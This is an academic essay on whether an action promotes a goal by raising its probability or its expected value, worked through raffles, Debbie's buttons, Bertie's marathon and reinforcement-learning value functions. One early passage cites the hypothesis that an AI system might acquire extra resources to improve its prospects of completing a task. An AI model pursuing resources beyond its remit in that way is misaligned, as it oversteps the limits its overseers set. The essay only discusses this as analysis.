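# Raising Probability or Raising Expected Value: How Reinforcement Learning Agents Treat Means to Goals

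## What a means is, and what a reward-trained agent is

A means to a goal is, roughly, an action that helps bring the goal about. Flicking a switch, for example, is a means to lighting a room. Philosophers study means under the heading of instrumental rationality, the part of practical reason that concerns taking suitable means to one's ends. Computer scientists also study means through reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a program by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. This training produces agents that act, or at least seem to act, for the sake of later results, so we can ask what makes an action a means for these agents, just as philosophers ask about people.

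Luke Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* (2019), raises the question with a raffle. The organisers will sell 500 tickets, the prize is a new bicycle, and Rhys, who wants the bicycle, is first in line. If he buys n tickets, his chance of winning is n/500, so buying all of them guarantees him the bicycle and buying 50 gives him one chance in ten. Leaving the cost aside, buying 50 tickets is plainly a means to the bicycle, even though Rhys would probably not win. It may count as a means because it makes the bicycle more likely, or because it raises the average value of what Rhys ends up with. In this raffle the two answers give the same number for every purchase, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

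Arguments about dangerous AI often don't distinguish between raising the probability of reaching a goal and raising expected value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests that a system may select actions that "improve its prospects of completing a task", and that extra resources could become useful to it for that reason alone. "Prospects" could mean the probability of finishing the task or the expected value of the result. An agent that tries to raise one will sometimes take gambles that an agent trying to raise the other would refuse.

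### Means, reasons and promotion

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a goal as a mental state that directs behaviour towards actions likely to achieve it and away from actions that are not. For example, someone whose goal is to run the Boston Marathon draws up a training plan, eats well and turns up at the starting line. But a habit can persist even when it serves no purpose.

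An action can be a means to an end by causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also includes actions that are part of the end (playing one measure of a sonata), meet a precondition for it (registering for a conference), or stop something from preventing it (vaccination before a school year). It includes actions that have only some chance of helping, so Rhys's 50 tickets are a means.

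Means matter to philosophers mainly because they give people reasons. You have a reason to visit the dentist because the visit helps you avoid toothache, which you have reason to do anyway. *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, by Kiesewetter and Gertken, calls a reason with this kind of explanation instrumental, and a reason without one final. Suppose you have a final reason to make your friend happy. Buying him a present is a means to that, stealing his money is a means to buying the present, and killing him is a means to stealing his money. If every reason to pursue an end gave you a reason to take the means, you would have a reason to kill him. Kiesewetter and Gertken therefore consider a principle on which reasons pass to means only from final reasons. This blocks the inference, because killing your friend is not a means to making him happy. They leave open what makes something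 a means.

Whether an action is a means to a goal appears to depend on the difference it makes to the goal, not just on whether it helps to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a medical example. A doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which is enough to relieve the patient's pain. If the doctor also gave Drug 2, it would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. Giving Drug 2 would then be among the causes of the relief. But the relief would have come without it, so the doctor seems to have no reason to take even the slightest trouble to give it.

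The relation that makes an action a means to a goal is usually called promotion. *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (Sharadin and Dellsén, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants $100 and receives a ticket in a fair lottery for $100. The ticket has promoted their goal, though they do not yet have the money.

Elson links promotion to reasons with two principles. If you have reason to bring about an outcome, then you have a promotional reason for an action if and only if the action would promote that outcome, and you have more such reason for one action than for another if and only if it would promote the outcome to a greater degree. The first principle is about whether an action promotes an outcome at all, and the second is about which action promotes it more. These questions are easy to confuse. Sharadin and Dellsén describe Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. His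 chance of finishing is 95% if he trains regularly, 20% if he trains sporadically and 0.1% if he does not train. Regular training promotes his goal best, but that doesn't mean sporadic training does nothing for it. To decide whether sporadic training promotes the goal at all, we need a baseline to compare it with, and philosophers dispute what that baseline should be. We can rank the three options without a baseline by comparing their percentages.

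How much an action promotes a goal seems to depend on how likely the goal is to be achieved afterward, even when the action is necessary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses an example from Jackson and Pargetter (1986) in which two professors each ought to review a book and must first accept the commission. After accepting, Professor Dispatch would very likely write the review, while Professor Procrastinate very likely would not. The end and the necessary step are the same for both, but Procrastinate appears to have less reason to accept. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, uses a single quantity to answer both of Elson's questions. An action is a means if it makes the end more probable than the worst available action would, and the size of the increase determines how much reason there is to do it.

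### Goals that come in degrees

Winning the bicycle is an all-or-nothing goal, so how well an action serves it depends only on the probability of winning. Other goals are graded, meaning they can be achieved to different degrees. Suppose Rhys deals in bicycles and wants as many as he can get. A second raffle also has 500 tickets, at five times the price, and its single prize is twenty bicycles. Rhys can afford either 50 tickets in the first raffle, for a 10% chance of one bicycle, or 10 tickets in the second, for a 2% chance of twenty.

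For the goal of getting a bicycle, the first raffle is five times better. For the goal of getting as many as possible, comparing probabilities doesn't show which raffle is better, because it is unclear which event's probability should count. The first raffle gives a better chance of getting at least one bicycle, but only the second can give ten or more. One natural solution is to compare the average yield over many repetitions, which is 0.1 bicycles per attempt for the first raffle and 0.4 for the second. Sharadin and Dellsén base their account of promotion on a similar average, that of how well each outcome fits the goal.

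### How reinforcement learning scores an agent

The official objective in reinforcement learning is a similar average. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state (such as the position on a chessboard), the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

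The return is the total reward over an episode. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps, and about 0.84 to one that takes 17, so discounting favours reaching the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. On that interpretation, the expected discounted value of a reward of 1 for reaching a goal is the probability of reaching it before the interaction ends.

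Returns vary with luck, so the theory works with expectations. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the return is distinct from the value, which is the return one should expect on average from a given state under a given policy. Two value functions do most of the work:

- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.
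- The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions available in s, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks it.

An action's advantage is Q minus V, and many training methods rely on it. The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return from the start.

Put a program in the dealer's place. There is one state and there are two actions, the episode ends with the draw, and the reward is the number of bicycles won. Then Q for the first raffle is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.1, and Q for the second is 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.4. If the policy picks the second raffle with probability p, then

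V = (1 − p) × 0.1 + p × 0.4 = 0.1 + 0.3p,

which is largest when p = 1. The best policy always enters the second raffle and comes away with nothing in 98 draws out of 100.

Now suppose the raffles stay the same, but the reward is 1 for winning anything and 0 otherwise. The action values become 0.1 and 0.02, V becomes 0.1 − 0.08p, and the best policy is always to enter the first raffle. Under this pass-or-fail reward, the expected return is the probability of success, so maximising one maximises the other. Both kinds of reward are commonly used. Murphy describes tasks in which the reward is 1 only if the agent reaches its goal state, and variants with a graded reward that measures how similar the current state is to the goal.

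### Utility and reward

Murphy points out that picking the policy with the highest expected return is an instance of a much older principle, maximising expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome given the action (decision theorists disagree over whether "given" should express evidence or causal influence). The classical justification is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, 2022), the theorem shows that decision-making that obeys certain axioms of rationality reduces to maximising the expectation of some utility function.

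On this view, the agent's preferences come first and utilities are numbers that represent them. Abel and Ho stress that the choice of numbers is partly arbitrary, since doubling every utility and adding seven gives numbers that represent exactly the same preferences. Utility also need not be proportional to the number of bicycles. If Rhys has little use for more than one, his utilities might be 1 for one bicycle and 1.5 for twenty. The first raffle then has an expected utility of 0.1 and the second 0.03, so he maximises expected utility by choosing the first, even though its expected number of bicycles is lower.

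A reward function, which designers use to score each step of training, is different from a utility function and does not even behave like one mathematically. Suppose a program must escape a maze and receives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would be harmless if these rewards were utilities of outcomes, but it makes the program score best by staying inside for as long as it can.

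Ordinary reward functions also cannot express every preference. Suppose an agent passes two junctions, reaches the second whichever way it turned at the first, and has no memory of that turn. We want it to turn the same way at both, and do not care which way. A reward that depends only on the current junction and the current turn cannot capture this. The scores for left-left and right-right have the same total as the scores for left-right and right-left, because both totals contain the same four rewards. The two good policies therefore cannot both score higher than the two bad ones. Abel and Ho report a theorem from earlier work by Abel and colleagues that, for any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward function of this type can express. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh have to add a constraint to the von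 Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to get from preferences to a sum of rewards.

A utility function describes what an agent prefers, while a reward function is part of the process that trained it, even when the two match mathematically. Textbooks tend to conflate them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), for example, overstates the role of the reward function in saying that its design "directly determines" which policy the agent learns. The reward determines which policies score well, but training may stop short of the best one, and policies that score equally in training may behave differently elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safety researchers have long worried about learned objectives diverging from the ones designers intended.

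### Objective, learning rule and trained agent

A reward-trained agent might treat actions as means because they raise a probability or because they raise an expected value. The question of which it does can be about the training objective (the formula that ranks policies), the learning rule (the procedure that changes the policy in response to experience), or how the trained agent itself chooses. Murphy's general picture of an agent allows for this separation, since a policy picks the actions while a distinct learning algorithm updates the policy's parameters more slowly. The two raffles show how the answers can differ.

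If reward equals the number of bicycles won, the objective favours the second raffle. But the learning rule typically has to work from samples because it has no access to the odds. After 20 entries in the second raffle, a program has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never having won. After 20 entries in the first, it has about an 88% chance of having won at least once. A rule that shifts the policy towards whatever has earned reward so far will therefore often move it to the first raffle, even though the objective favours the second. More samples eventually correct this error, provided the program keeps entering the second raffle.

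If they do, and the trained program reliably enters the second raffle, it may be multiplying prizes by probabilities, or it may be following a cruder rule that ignores probabilities, such as "enter the raffle with the biggest prize". The two rules would lead to different choices if the program could enter either the first raffle or one with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a thousand bicycles. A program that computes expectations would choose the first raffle, because it is worth 0.1 bicycles on average and the other only 0.001. A program that follows the cruder rule would choose the thousand-bicycle raffle. Nobody could distinguish the two programs using their training records, because both bought the same tickets every time.

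## Promoting a goal by raising its probability

Probabilism about promotion is the view that an action promotes a goal when it makes the goal more likely than some baseline. As a schema, action A promotes goal G if and only if

P(G | A) > B,

where P(G | A) is the probability of G given A, and B is the baseline. Rhys has no chance of the bicycle without a raffle ticket, so almost any sensible baseline implies that buying some promotes his goal. The proposed baselines come apart when an agent has more than two options, or when the goal will come about whatever the agent does.

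The schema also leaves open what kind of probability P is. Behrends and DiPaolo (2016), in *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, call this the Interpretation Question and argue that nobody has answered it well. P might be an objective chance (a tendency in the world), someone's degree of belief, or the degree to which the evidence supports G. Determinism is a problem for the objective reading, because on some views every chance in a deterministic world is 0 or 1 and no action can raise one. Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, uses objective probabilities anyway, and accepts that this commits him to holding either that the world is not deterministic or that determinism is compatible with objective chances. Elson allows either objective chances or highly idealised degrees of belief. The cases below stipulate their probabilities, so we can compare baselines without settling this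 question.

### Compared with doing nothing

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder argues that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. In the $100 lottery that Sharadin and Dellsén describe, someone who does nothing has a 0.002 chance of getting the money, and someone who buys one of the 100 tickets has a 0.01 chance. On this view, buying a ticket promotes the goal.

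But sometimes doing nothing is the way to get what you want. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, imagine Austin, who wants something to happen later. A schemer called Black has arranged for it to happen if and only if Austin does nothing now. Austin plainly has a reason to do nothing. On Schroeder's account, though, doing nothing would have to make the goal more likely than doing nothing does, which is impossible. Elson calls this the problem of the sticky baseline: promotion requires exceeding the baseline, so there can never be a reason to stay at it. He also reports Daan Evers's complaint that "doing nothing" is unclear, since the same stillness could equally be described as being patient or standing firm.

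Elson offers Schroeder a defence against the Austin case, on which an action dis-promotes a goal if it makes the goal less likely than the baseline. Doing anything would lower Austin's chance from 1 to 0, so he has a reason against each of those actions and most reason to do nothing. This fits ordinary speech fairly well, since we would probably say that Austin avoided spoiling his chances, rather than that he promoted his goal by sitting still. Elson still rejects the baseline as an account of reasons, because it ranks Austin's options correctly but implies that nothing counts in favour of the best one.

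### Compared with not doing the action

Stephen Finlay, in *The Reasons That Matter* (2006), compares an action with what would have happened if the agent had not done it. This handles Austin's case easily, because if he had done something instead of nothing, he would not have got what he wanted.

Behrends and DiPaolo have a different case against Finlay, and much of the later debate turns on it. Debbie has some desire, and there are three buttons in front of her. Button A and button B would each guarantee that she gets what she wants. If she presses button C (or, as Elson adds, if she does nothing), she will not get it. Debbie presses A, but if she had not pressed A she would have pressed B. Since B was certain in the absence of A,

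P(G | not A) = P(G | B) = 1,

and P(G | A) is also 1. Pressing A therefore does not raise the probability of Debbie's goal above Finlay's baseline, and his account implies that she did not promote it. Yet she pressed a button and got what she wanted as a direct result.

One might defend Finlay by treating "pressing A or B" as a single action, since Debbie would have failed if she had pressed neither. Behrends and DiPaolo reply that we need a reason for treating the two as one, and they see none if Debbie has a small extra reason to prefer A and so intends to press A in particular.

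They give two arguments that Debbie did promote her desire. The first is that doing something that results in a desire's fulfilment is enough to promote it. The second is that she has more reason to press A than to press C, so she must have some reason to press A. The second argument fails if there can also be reasons against actions. Pressing C would take Debbie's chance from 1 to 0, so even on Finlay's baseline she has a strong reason against it, and that reason alone would explain why she should prefer A. Their case against Finlay therefore depends largely on the first argument.

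### Goals that will come about anyway

The first argument relies on the principle that an action promotes an outcome if it causes that outcome, which Lin (2018) calls the Sufficiency Principle in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion*. Behrends and DiPaolo support the principle with a case in which the agent gets what she wants whatever she does. Julie knows that pressing the only button in front of her will get her what she wants. She does not know that if she leaves the button alone, Black will step in and get it for her. She presses the button, so Black does nothing. Behrends and DiPaolo find it implausible that someone waiting in the background could stop Julie's action from promoting her desire.

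Fischer replies that our intuitions are a poor guide here. In everyday life, causing something and making it more likely nearly always go together, so we have had little practice in telling which of them we mean by "promote". He gives the example of a letter that has just arrived in his post box. He wants to read it today, and if he does not fetch it, his wife will bring it to him. Fetching the letter affects how he comes to read it, but not whether he does. Fischer takes this distinction from Carolina Sartorio, who describes a runaway train heading towards someone stuck on the tracks. Flipping a switch would send the train onto an empty sidetrack, but if nobody flips it, the train will derail harmlessly before it reaches the person. The switch therefore affects the train's route but not whether anyone gets hurt. Fischer argues that if reasons come from desires, an action has to affect whether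 a desire is fulfilled, not just how.

The blog post *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015) adds the argument that any real reason must be strong enough to outweigh some weaker opposing reason. But if pressing the button takes Julie the slightest effort, she would do better to leave it to Black. Her supposed reason could not outweigh anything, so it is not a reason. A commenter on the post objected that someone facing two buttons that both work surely has a reason to press each. The reply was that she has one reason, to press one or the other, and does not have double the reason to press both.

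I think the argument from weight succeeds against the Sufficiency Principle, but it does not settle Debbie's case. Julie gets what she wants whatever she does, whereas Debbie could press C and fail. Debbie's reason to press A could not outweigh even a small drawback if the alternative is B, but it could outweigh a large one if the alternative is C.

Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, tries to keep probabilism while agreeing that both Debbie and Julie promote their desires. He compares the goal's likelihood after the action with its "antecedent intrinsic likelihood", which ignores outside interference. A fair die, he says, has an intrinsic likelihood of about 0.166 of coming up 3, even if God always keeps it rolling until it lands on 3. Similarly, the intrinsic likelihood that Julie gets what she wants is below 1, because she might not press the button and Black's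 readiness to help counts as outside interference.

This proposal depends on the word "intrinsic". Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, proves that in a case like Debbie's the ordinary prior probability of the goal is already 1. Since P(G | A) and P(G | not A) are both 1, the prior P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | not A) × P(not A) equals P(A) + (1 − P(A)) = 1. Coates therefore needs a clear line between intrinsic and extrinsic facts, which is hard to draw. Rhys's chance in the raffle depends on how many tickets other people hold. Those tickets seem no more intrinsic to his winning than Black is to Julie's success, but a baseline that ignored them would be useless.

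### Compared with the chance beforehand

Lin proposes a simpler baseline, on which promoting a goal means making it more likely than it was before the action. "Making" is meant causally, so a rise in probability that merely coincides with the action does not count. Whether Debbie promotes her desire then depends on whether there was some chance that she would press C, which the story leaves open. If there was, the prior probability of her goal was below 1 and pressing A raised it. If not, the prior probability was already 1 and pressing A did not raise it. According to Elson, Lin considers both verdicts correct.

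Sharadin and Dellsén use Bertie's marathon against this baseline. Bertie is conscientious, and before he starts, the probabilities are as follows:

| Option | Chance that Bertie takes it | Chance of finishing if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Regular training | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sporadic training | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| No training | 0.02 | 0.001 |

His prior chance of finishing is the average of the last column, weighted by the middle one:

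0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.856.

This is the same kind of average as the state value V in reinforcement learning. If Bertie trains regularly, his chance of finishing rises from 0.856 to 0.95. If he trains sporadically, it falls to 0.2, so on Lin's account sporadic training counts against finishing. Sharadin and Dellsén find this very awkward, because sporadic training makes him 200 times as likely to finish as no training does. Sporadic training also counts against finishing on Finlay's baseline, because if Bertie does not train sporadically, he will almost certainly train regularly, and his chance of finishing is about 0.929.

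The verdict is somewhat plausible. If a friend expected Bertie to train regularly and then heard that he had begun a sporadic programme, the friend would think he had hurt his chances. But if Bertie is lazy, and the probabilities are swapped so that he has a 0.02 chance of training regularly and a 0.88 chance of not training, his prior chance of finishing is about 0.04, and sporadic training raises it to 0.2. The same training now promotes his goal, although it would improve his fitness no more than before. Lin is aware of cases like this. Elson reports that Lin thinks the odd verdicts may be worth accepting if someone can build a convincing account of reasons around the view.

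Elson's own objection concerns agents who are certain to act well. Suppose Debbie has only two buttons, A, which gets her what she wants, and C, which does not. If the probability that she will press A is p, her prior chance of success is also p, and pressing A raises it to 1, a rise of 1 − p. The rise is 0.5 if p is 0.5, but only 0.01 if p is 0.99. If she is certain to press A, there is no rise, so pressing A does not promote her desire and she has no reason to do it. These cases differ only in her disposition to press the right button. We would like to explain her reliability by saying that she acts on a good reason, but on this view she no longer has that reason once she is completely reliable. The objection also applies if the button is fallible. If A works 70% of the time and she is certain to press it, her chance of success is 0.7 both before and after she presses it.

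Lin replies that it is unclear whether an agent's probability of acting is ever exactly 1. Elson finds this unsatisfying because invented cases are normal in this debate, and a case in which Debbie is certain to press A is no more artificial than the one Lin discusses, in which she has no chance of pressing C.

A better defence is that Lin's baseline always ranks the two buttons correctly. Pressing C lowers Debbie's chance by p, and pressing A raises it by 1 − p, so the gap between them is 1 whatever p is. Her habits affect only how much of that gap counts as a reason for A and how much as a reason against C. Likewise, regular training beats sporadic training by 0.75 whether Bertie is conscientious or lazy. Elson considers a similar defence and concedes that the ranking stays correct, but he finds it unacceptable that whether there is a reason for an action should depend on the agent's dispositions.

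### Compared with the worst option

To avoid depending on the agent's habits, we could use a baseline that ignores them. Elson first considers a plain average, which treats every available action as equally likely, and rejects it. Rhys can buy any number of tickets from 0 to 500, so his average chance is 50%, and by this standard buying ten tickets would not promote his winning. The average also depends on how finely we divide his options. Suppose Rhys can buy 100 tickets, 40 or none. His chances are 20%, 8% and 0, which average 9.3%, so buying 40 does not promote his goal. But if we count keeping the money and spending it on lunch as two ways of buying none, the average drops to 7%, and buying 40 does promote it.

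Elson therefore sets the baseline as low as possible. On his view, which he calls Minimal Probabilism, an action promotes a goal if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have made the goal less likely. Bedke uses the same threshold. Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A, provided that she was able to press C. This holds even if there was no chance that she would press C, because someone can be able to do a thing that she is certain not to do. Minimal Probabilism thus avoids the objection about reliable agents. If C were locked in a glass case and her only options were A and B, nothing she did would promote her desire.

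Elson accepts that we cannot promote what we cannot affect. Suppose Smith will die of old age before the century ends unless you shoot him today. If you shoot him, you cause his death, but you do not promote the outcome that he is dead by the end of the century, because that was certain anyway. You may still promote the outcome that he dies today.

The problem with such a low baseline is that nearly every action counts as promoting the goal. Elson's example is someone who has $10,000 and wants to have $20,000 in ten years. The chance of this is 0.7 if he invests the money, 0.3 if he puts it in a savings account, 0.1 if he does nothing, 0.05 if he gives half of it to charity and 0.01 if he gives it all away. Minimal Probabilism implies that giving away half promotes his goal of doubling his money, because he could have given away all of it.

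Elson defends this by adding a second goal. Suppose the man also badly wants to be on his old college's list of donors, which any substantial gift would achieve. Now he should give half rather than all, because that leaves him a better chance of doubling his money. Elson argues that the consideration favouring half already existed before the second goal was added, but we had no reason to mention it while better options were open. The example shows that the difference between 0.05 and 0.01 matters. It is less clear that the difference is a reason for giving half, since a reason against giving everything would explain the choice equally well.

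A low baseline also makes promotion depend on bad options that nobody would consider. If Fischer's only choices are to fetch his letter or to wait for his wife to bring it, neither promotes his reading it today. If he could also burn it, then both fetching it and waiting promote his goal.

### Compared with whatever you name

Sharadin and Dellsén respond to the same cases by replacing the fixed baseline with an alternative action. They say promotion is a relation between a goal and two actions, where doing A rather than B promotes G if and only if P(G | A) > P(G | B). Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A rather than C, but not by pressing A rather than B. Bertie promotes his by training sporadically rather than not at all, but not by training sporadically rather than regularly. These verdicts don't depend on how likely Debbie and Bertie were to take each option.

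The accounts give these verdicts on the three main cases:

| Baseline | Does Debbie promote her goal by pressing A? | Does Austin by doing nothing? | Does Bertie by training sporadically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Yes | No | Yes, if not training counts as doing nothing |
| Not doing the action | No | Yes | No |
| The chance beforehand | Only if she might have pressed C | Yes, unless he was certain to do nothing | No |
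| The worst available option | Yes, if she could have pressed C | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever the speaker names | Rather than C, but not rather than B | Rather than anything else | Rather than not training, but not rather than training regularly |

On the contrastive view, an action promotes a goal only relative to an alternative. Yet we say that buying a lottery ticket promotes the goal of winning without naming an alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such remarks as shorthand in which the context supplies the alternative, and they suggest that in ordinary conversation the alternative is usually not doing the action. This works for lottery tickets, but it brings back Finlay's problem about Debbie. If she had not pressed A, she would have pressed B, so pressing A rather than not pressing it does not promote her desire. Sharadin and Dellsén accept this result. To conclude that Debbie does promote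 her desire, as most people want to, a contrastivist has to say that we compare A with C when we hear her story. Perhaps we do, but Elson objects that it seems clear that Debbie promotes her desire, and that appealing to context is unsatisfying without a serious argument.

Contrastivists also have to explain how promotion is connected with reasons. As Elson describes Justin Snedegar's view, there is a reason to choose an action from a set of options only if it serves some objective better than every other option in the set. If the set is everything Rhys can do, he has no reason to buy 499 tickets, because he could buy 500. Snedegar wants to avoid saying that one fact, given one objective, can be a reason both for and against the same action, but Elson thinks it can. Suppose you want the strongest coffee you can find. The fact that there is fairly strong coffee in the study is a reason to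 go there, given that the coffee in the bathroom is weak, and a reason not to go there, given that there is espresso in the kitchen.

Minimal Probabilism and the contrastive view both rank actions by P(G | A), so the difference between them matters little to an agent who has one goal and must choose an action. Elson says that this ranking already settles which action there is most reason to do, and he adds a baseline only because omitting one seems to him too revisionary.

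### Goals that cannot be fully achieved

Every version of probabilism has trouble with goals whose probability is always zero. Suppose an ascetic, whom Elson calls Agatha, wants none of her desires to be fulfilled. She cannot get this, because if all her other desires failed, this one would be fulfilled. Somebody offers her a pill that will frustrate half of her desires. Sharadin and Dellsén think she has a reason to take it, because it promotes her ascetic desire. No probabilist can agree, since the probability of fulfilling that desire is 0 whether or not she takes the pill. Choosing a different baseline or making promotion contrastive does not help.

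Sharadin first raised the objection, using the example of someone who wants to have no desires at all. In another of his examples, a person who wants to live forever can take a pill that adds a thousand years to her life. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, answer that a related desire may supply the reason. Somebody who wants to live forever probably also wants to live another thousand years, and the pill certainly promotes that. They test this by changing what else the agent wants. Suppose she wants to have no desires, but if she must have any, she wants to have many. It is then far from obvious that her impossible desire to have none gives her a reason to undergo Buddhist training that would leave her with a few. They recommend checking for related desires before attributing a reason to any particular desire.

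Lin gives the same reply about the ascetic, who presumably also wants as few of her desires as possible to be fulfilled. He then supposes that she has no such related desire and that the pill is mildly unpleasant to take. He thinks she then has more reason to refuse the pill than to take it, however slight the unpleasantness, so the impossible desire gives her no reason at all. The blog post applied the same test of weight to Julie.

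One defence of the objection is Sharadin's *Checking the Neighborhood* (2016), which accepts the advice to check the neighbourhood but argues that a neighbouring argument against probabilism remains. As Sharadin and Dellsén summarise it, the ascetic's wish for fewer fulfilled desires needs explaining, and the best explanation is that having this wish promotes her impossible desire. They admit that this relies on two contentious assumptions: that she must have a reason for the wish, and that reasons for desires work the same way as reasons for actions.

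They also reject Lin's intuition about the unpleasant pill and reply with a case of two pills, one of which frustrates everything the other does plus one more desire. If the impossible desire gives no reason to take either pill, then it gives no more reason to take the stronger one than the weaker one. They call this result "bewildering", while Elson calls it "wholly natural". Finally, they reply that reasons from impossible desires might be real but always outweighed by reasons from achievable ones. Such a reason could still break a tie between two pills with no drawbacks, so being outweighed by every ordinary drawback would not prove that it had no weight.

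Elson tries to get past this clash of intuitions with a case in which a neighbouring desire is unlikely. He imagines being in Montreal and wanting to drive across Canada to see the sun set over the Pacific. The world has run out of fuel, and he has only enough to reach Saskatchewan. Driving there would bring him closer to the coast, but it seems completely pointless to him, and going to the western end of the province would be no better than going to the eastern end. Similarly, somebody who longs to visit another star has no reason to take the lift up a tall building just to get slightly nearer to one.

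I think these examples show that coming closer to an impossible goal does not always give us a reason. But the neighbouring-desire reply has trouble with the two-pill case, because "as few fulfilled desires as possible" is not a good all-or-nothing goal there. If a pill that frustrates 51 desires is available, taking one that frustrates 50 does not achieve that goal, so probabilism would give Agatha no more reason to take the weaker pill than to take neither. Yet somebody with that desire would surely prefer the weaker pill to nothing.

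A probabilist can avoid this by giving Agatha a series of goals: that at least one of her desires is frustrated, that at least two are, and so on. DiPaolo and Behrends note that Finlay handles similar cases with a scale of separate ends. With Agatha's series, the weaker pill achieves 50 of the goals and the stronger one 51. The driver who wants an ocean sunset has no such series, so he has no reason to set off for Saskatchewan. If a pill's effects are uncertain, the probabilities of all the goals in the series add up to the expected number of frustrated desires. A probabilist who counts each of these goals equally therefore ranks the pills by an expected value, which is close to the expected fit that Sharadin and Dellsén propose instead of probability.

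## Promoting a goal by raising expected value

Agatha cannot fulfil her ascetic desire, but a pill that frustrates half of her other desires seems to bring her nearer to it. To account for this, Sharadin at first kept probability and added a second way of promoting a goal, based on fit. A desire describes how the world should be, and fit is how well the world matches that description. If someone wants six bars of chocolate, a world in which they have four fits the desire better than one in which they have three. At this stage, fit only ranks worlds and does not measure how much better one fits than another.

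Improving fit cannot be the only way to promote a goal. Sharadin imagines that he wants to go to the State Fair and that his car has no petrol. Filling the tank promotes his goal, but being at home with a full tank fits his desire no better than being at home with an empty one. The full tank only makes it more likely that he will get there. He therefore proposes that an action promotes a goal if it improves the fit, as Agatha's pill does, or if it raises the probability of full success, as filling the tank does.

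Sharadin noticed an awkward consequence of the account. Someone wants six bars, has five, and can trade four of them for a slight chance of winning five more. Taking the bet will almost certainly leave them with one bar, but it makes six a little more likely, so on the either/or account it promotes their goal. Sharadin accepted this. He argued that an action can advance a goal in one respect and set it back in another, just as an activist whose pleas for pollution controls backfire has still added a voice to the cause. He was open to a single measure that would weigh the two respects against each other, but he saw no need for one. He also warned that such a measure could not simply multiply the probability of full success by the degree of fit, because the product would be zero for every impossible goal.

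Sharadin and Dellsén later rejected the either/or account for two reasons. First, it doesn't measure how much an action promotes a goal. Giving a chocolate lover a bar and giving them one of a million tickets in a lottery for a bar both promote their goal, but the account provides no way to rank the bar above the ticket. One could add weights for probability and fit, but there are infinitely many ways to do so and the account gives no reason to choose any of them. Second, it gives the wrong result when probability and fit move in opposite directions, because it implies that an action promotes the goal if it raises either one even slightly, no matter how much it lowers the other.

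### Expected fit

Their replacement uses one quantity, the expected fit of an action:

EF(A) = Σ P(o | A) × F(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and F(o) is the outcome's fit, now a number from 0 (the goal is completely frustrated) to 1 (it is completely satisfied), with better fits always getting higher numbers. Sharadin and Dellsén suggest thinking of F as the proportion of the desire that is satisfied. Doing A rather than B promotes the goal if and only if EF(A) > EF(B), and they take EF(A) − EF(B) as a natural measure of how much. The chocolate lover's bar has an expected fit of 1 and the lottery ticket 0.000001, so the bar promotes the goal far more.

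The formula avoids the problem Sharadin warned about because it multiplies the fit of each outcome by that outcome's probability. Partial successes therefore count even when full success is impossible. If fit for Agatha is the share of her desires that go unfulfilled, the pill raises her expected fit, although no pill could raise it to 1. If a program's only reward is F(o), received at the end of an undiscounted episode, the expected fit of its last action is the familiar action value Q.

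Sharadin and Dellsén test their account on two trades. In both, Annie wants 100 bars of chocolate and has no other way to get any. Suppose fit is the number of bars she gets divided by 100.

In the first trade, Annie has 49 bars and can swap them all for one ticket in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a single prize of 100 bars. The expected fits are:

- Keep the bars: 1 × 0.49 = 0.49.
- Take the ticket: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

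The swap raises her chance of getting 100 bars from 0 to 0.01, so it promotes her goal according to probabilism and the either/or account. It also cuts her expected fit from 0.49 to 0.01, so on the new account, refusing the swap promotes her goal.

In the second trade, Annie has no bars but holds 49 of the 100 tickets, and can swap all of them for a single bar. Keeping the tickets has an expected fit of 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0 = 0.49, and taking the bar has an expected fit of 0.01. The swap also lowers the probability of full success from 0.49 to 0, so probabilists agree that she should refuse. The swap looks good only if one compares the probable outcomes, because Annie would probably lose the lottery and one bar fits her desire better than none. Under the either/or account, that is enough for the swap to promote her goal.

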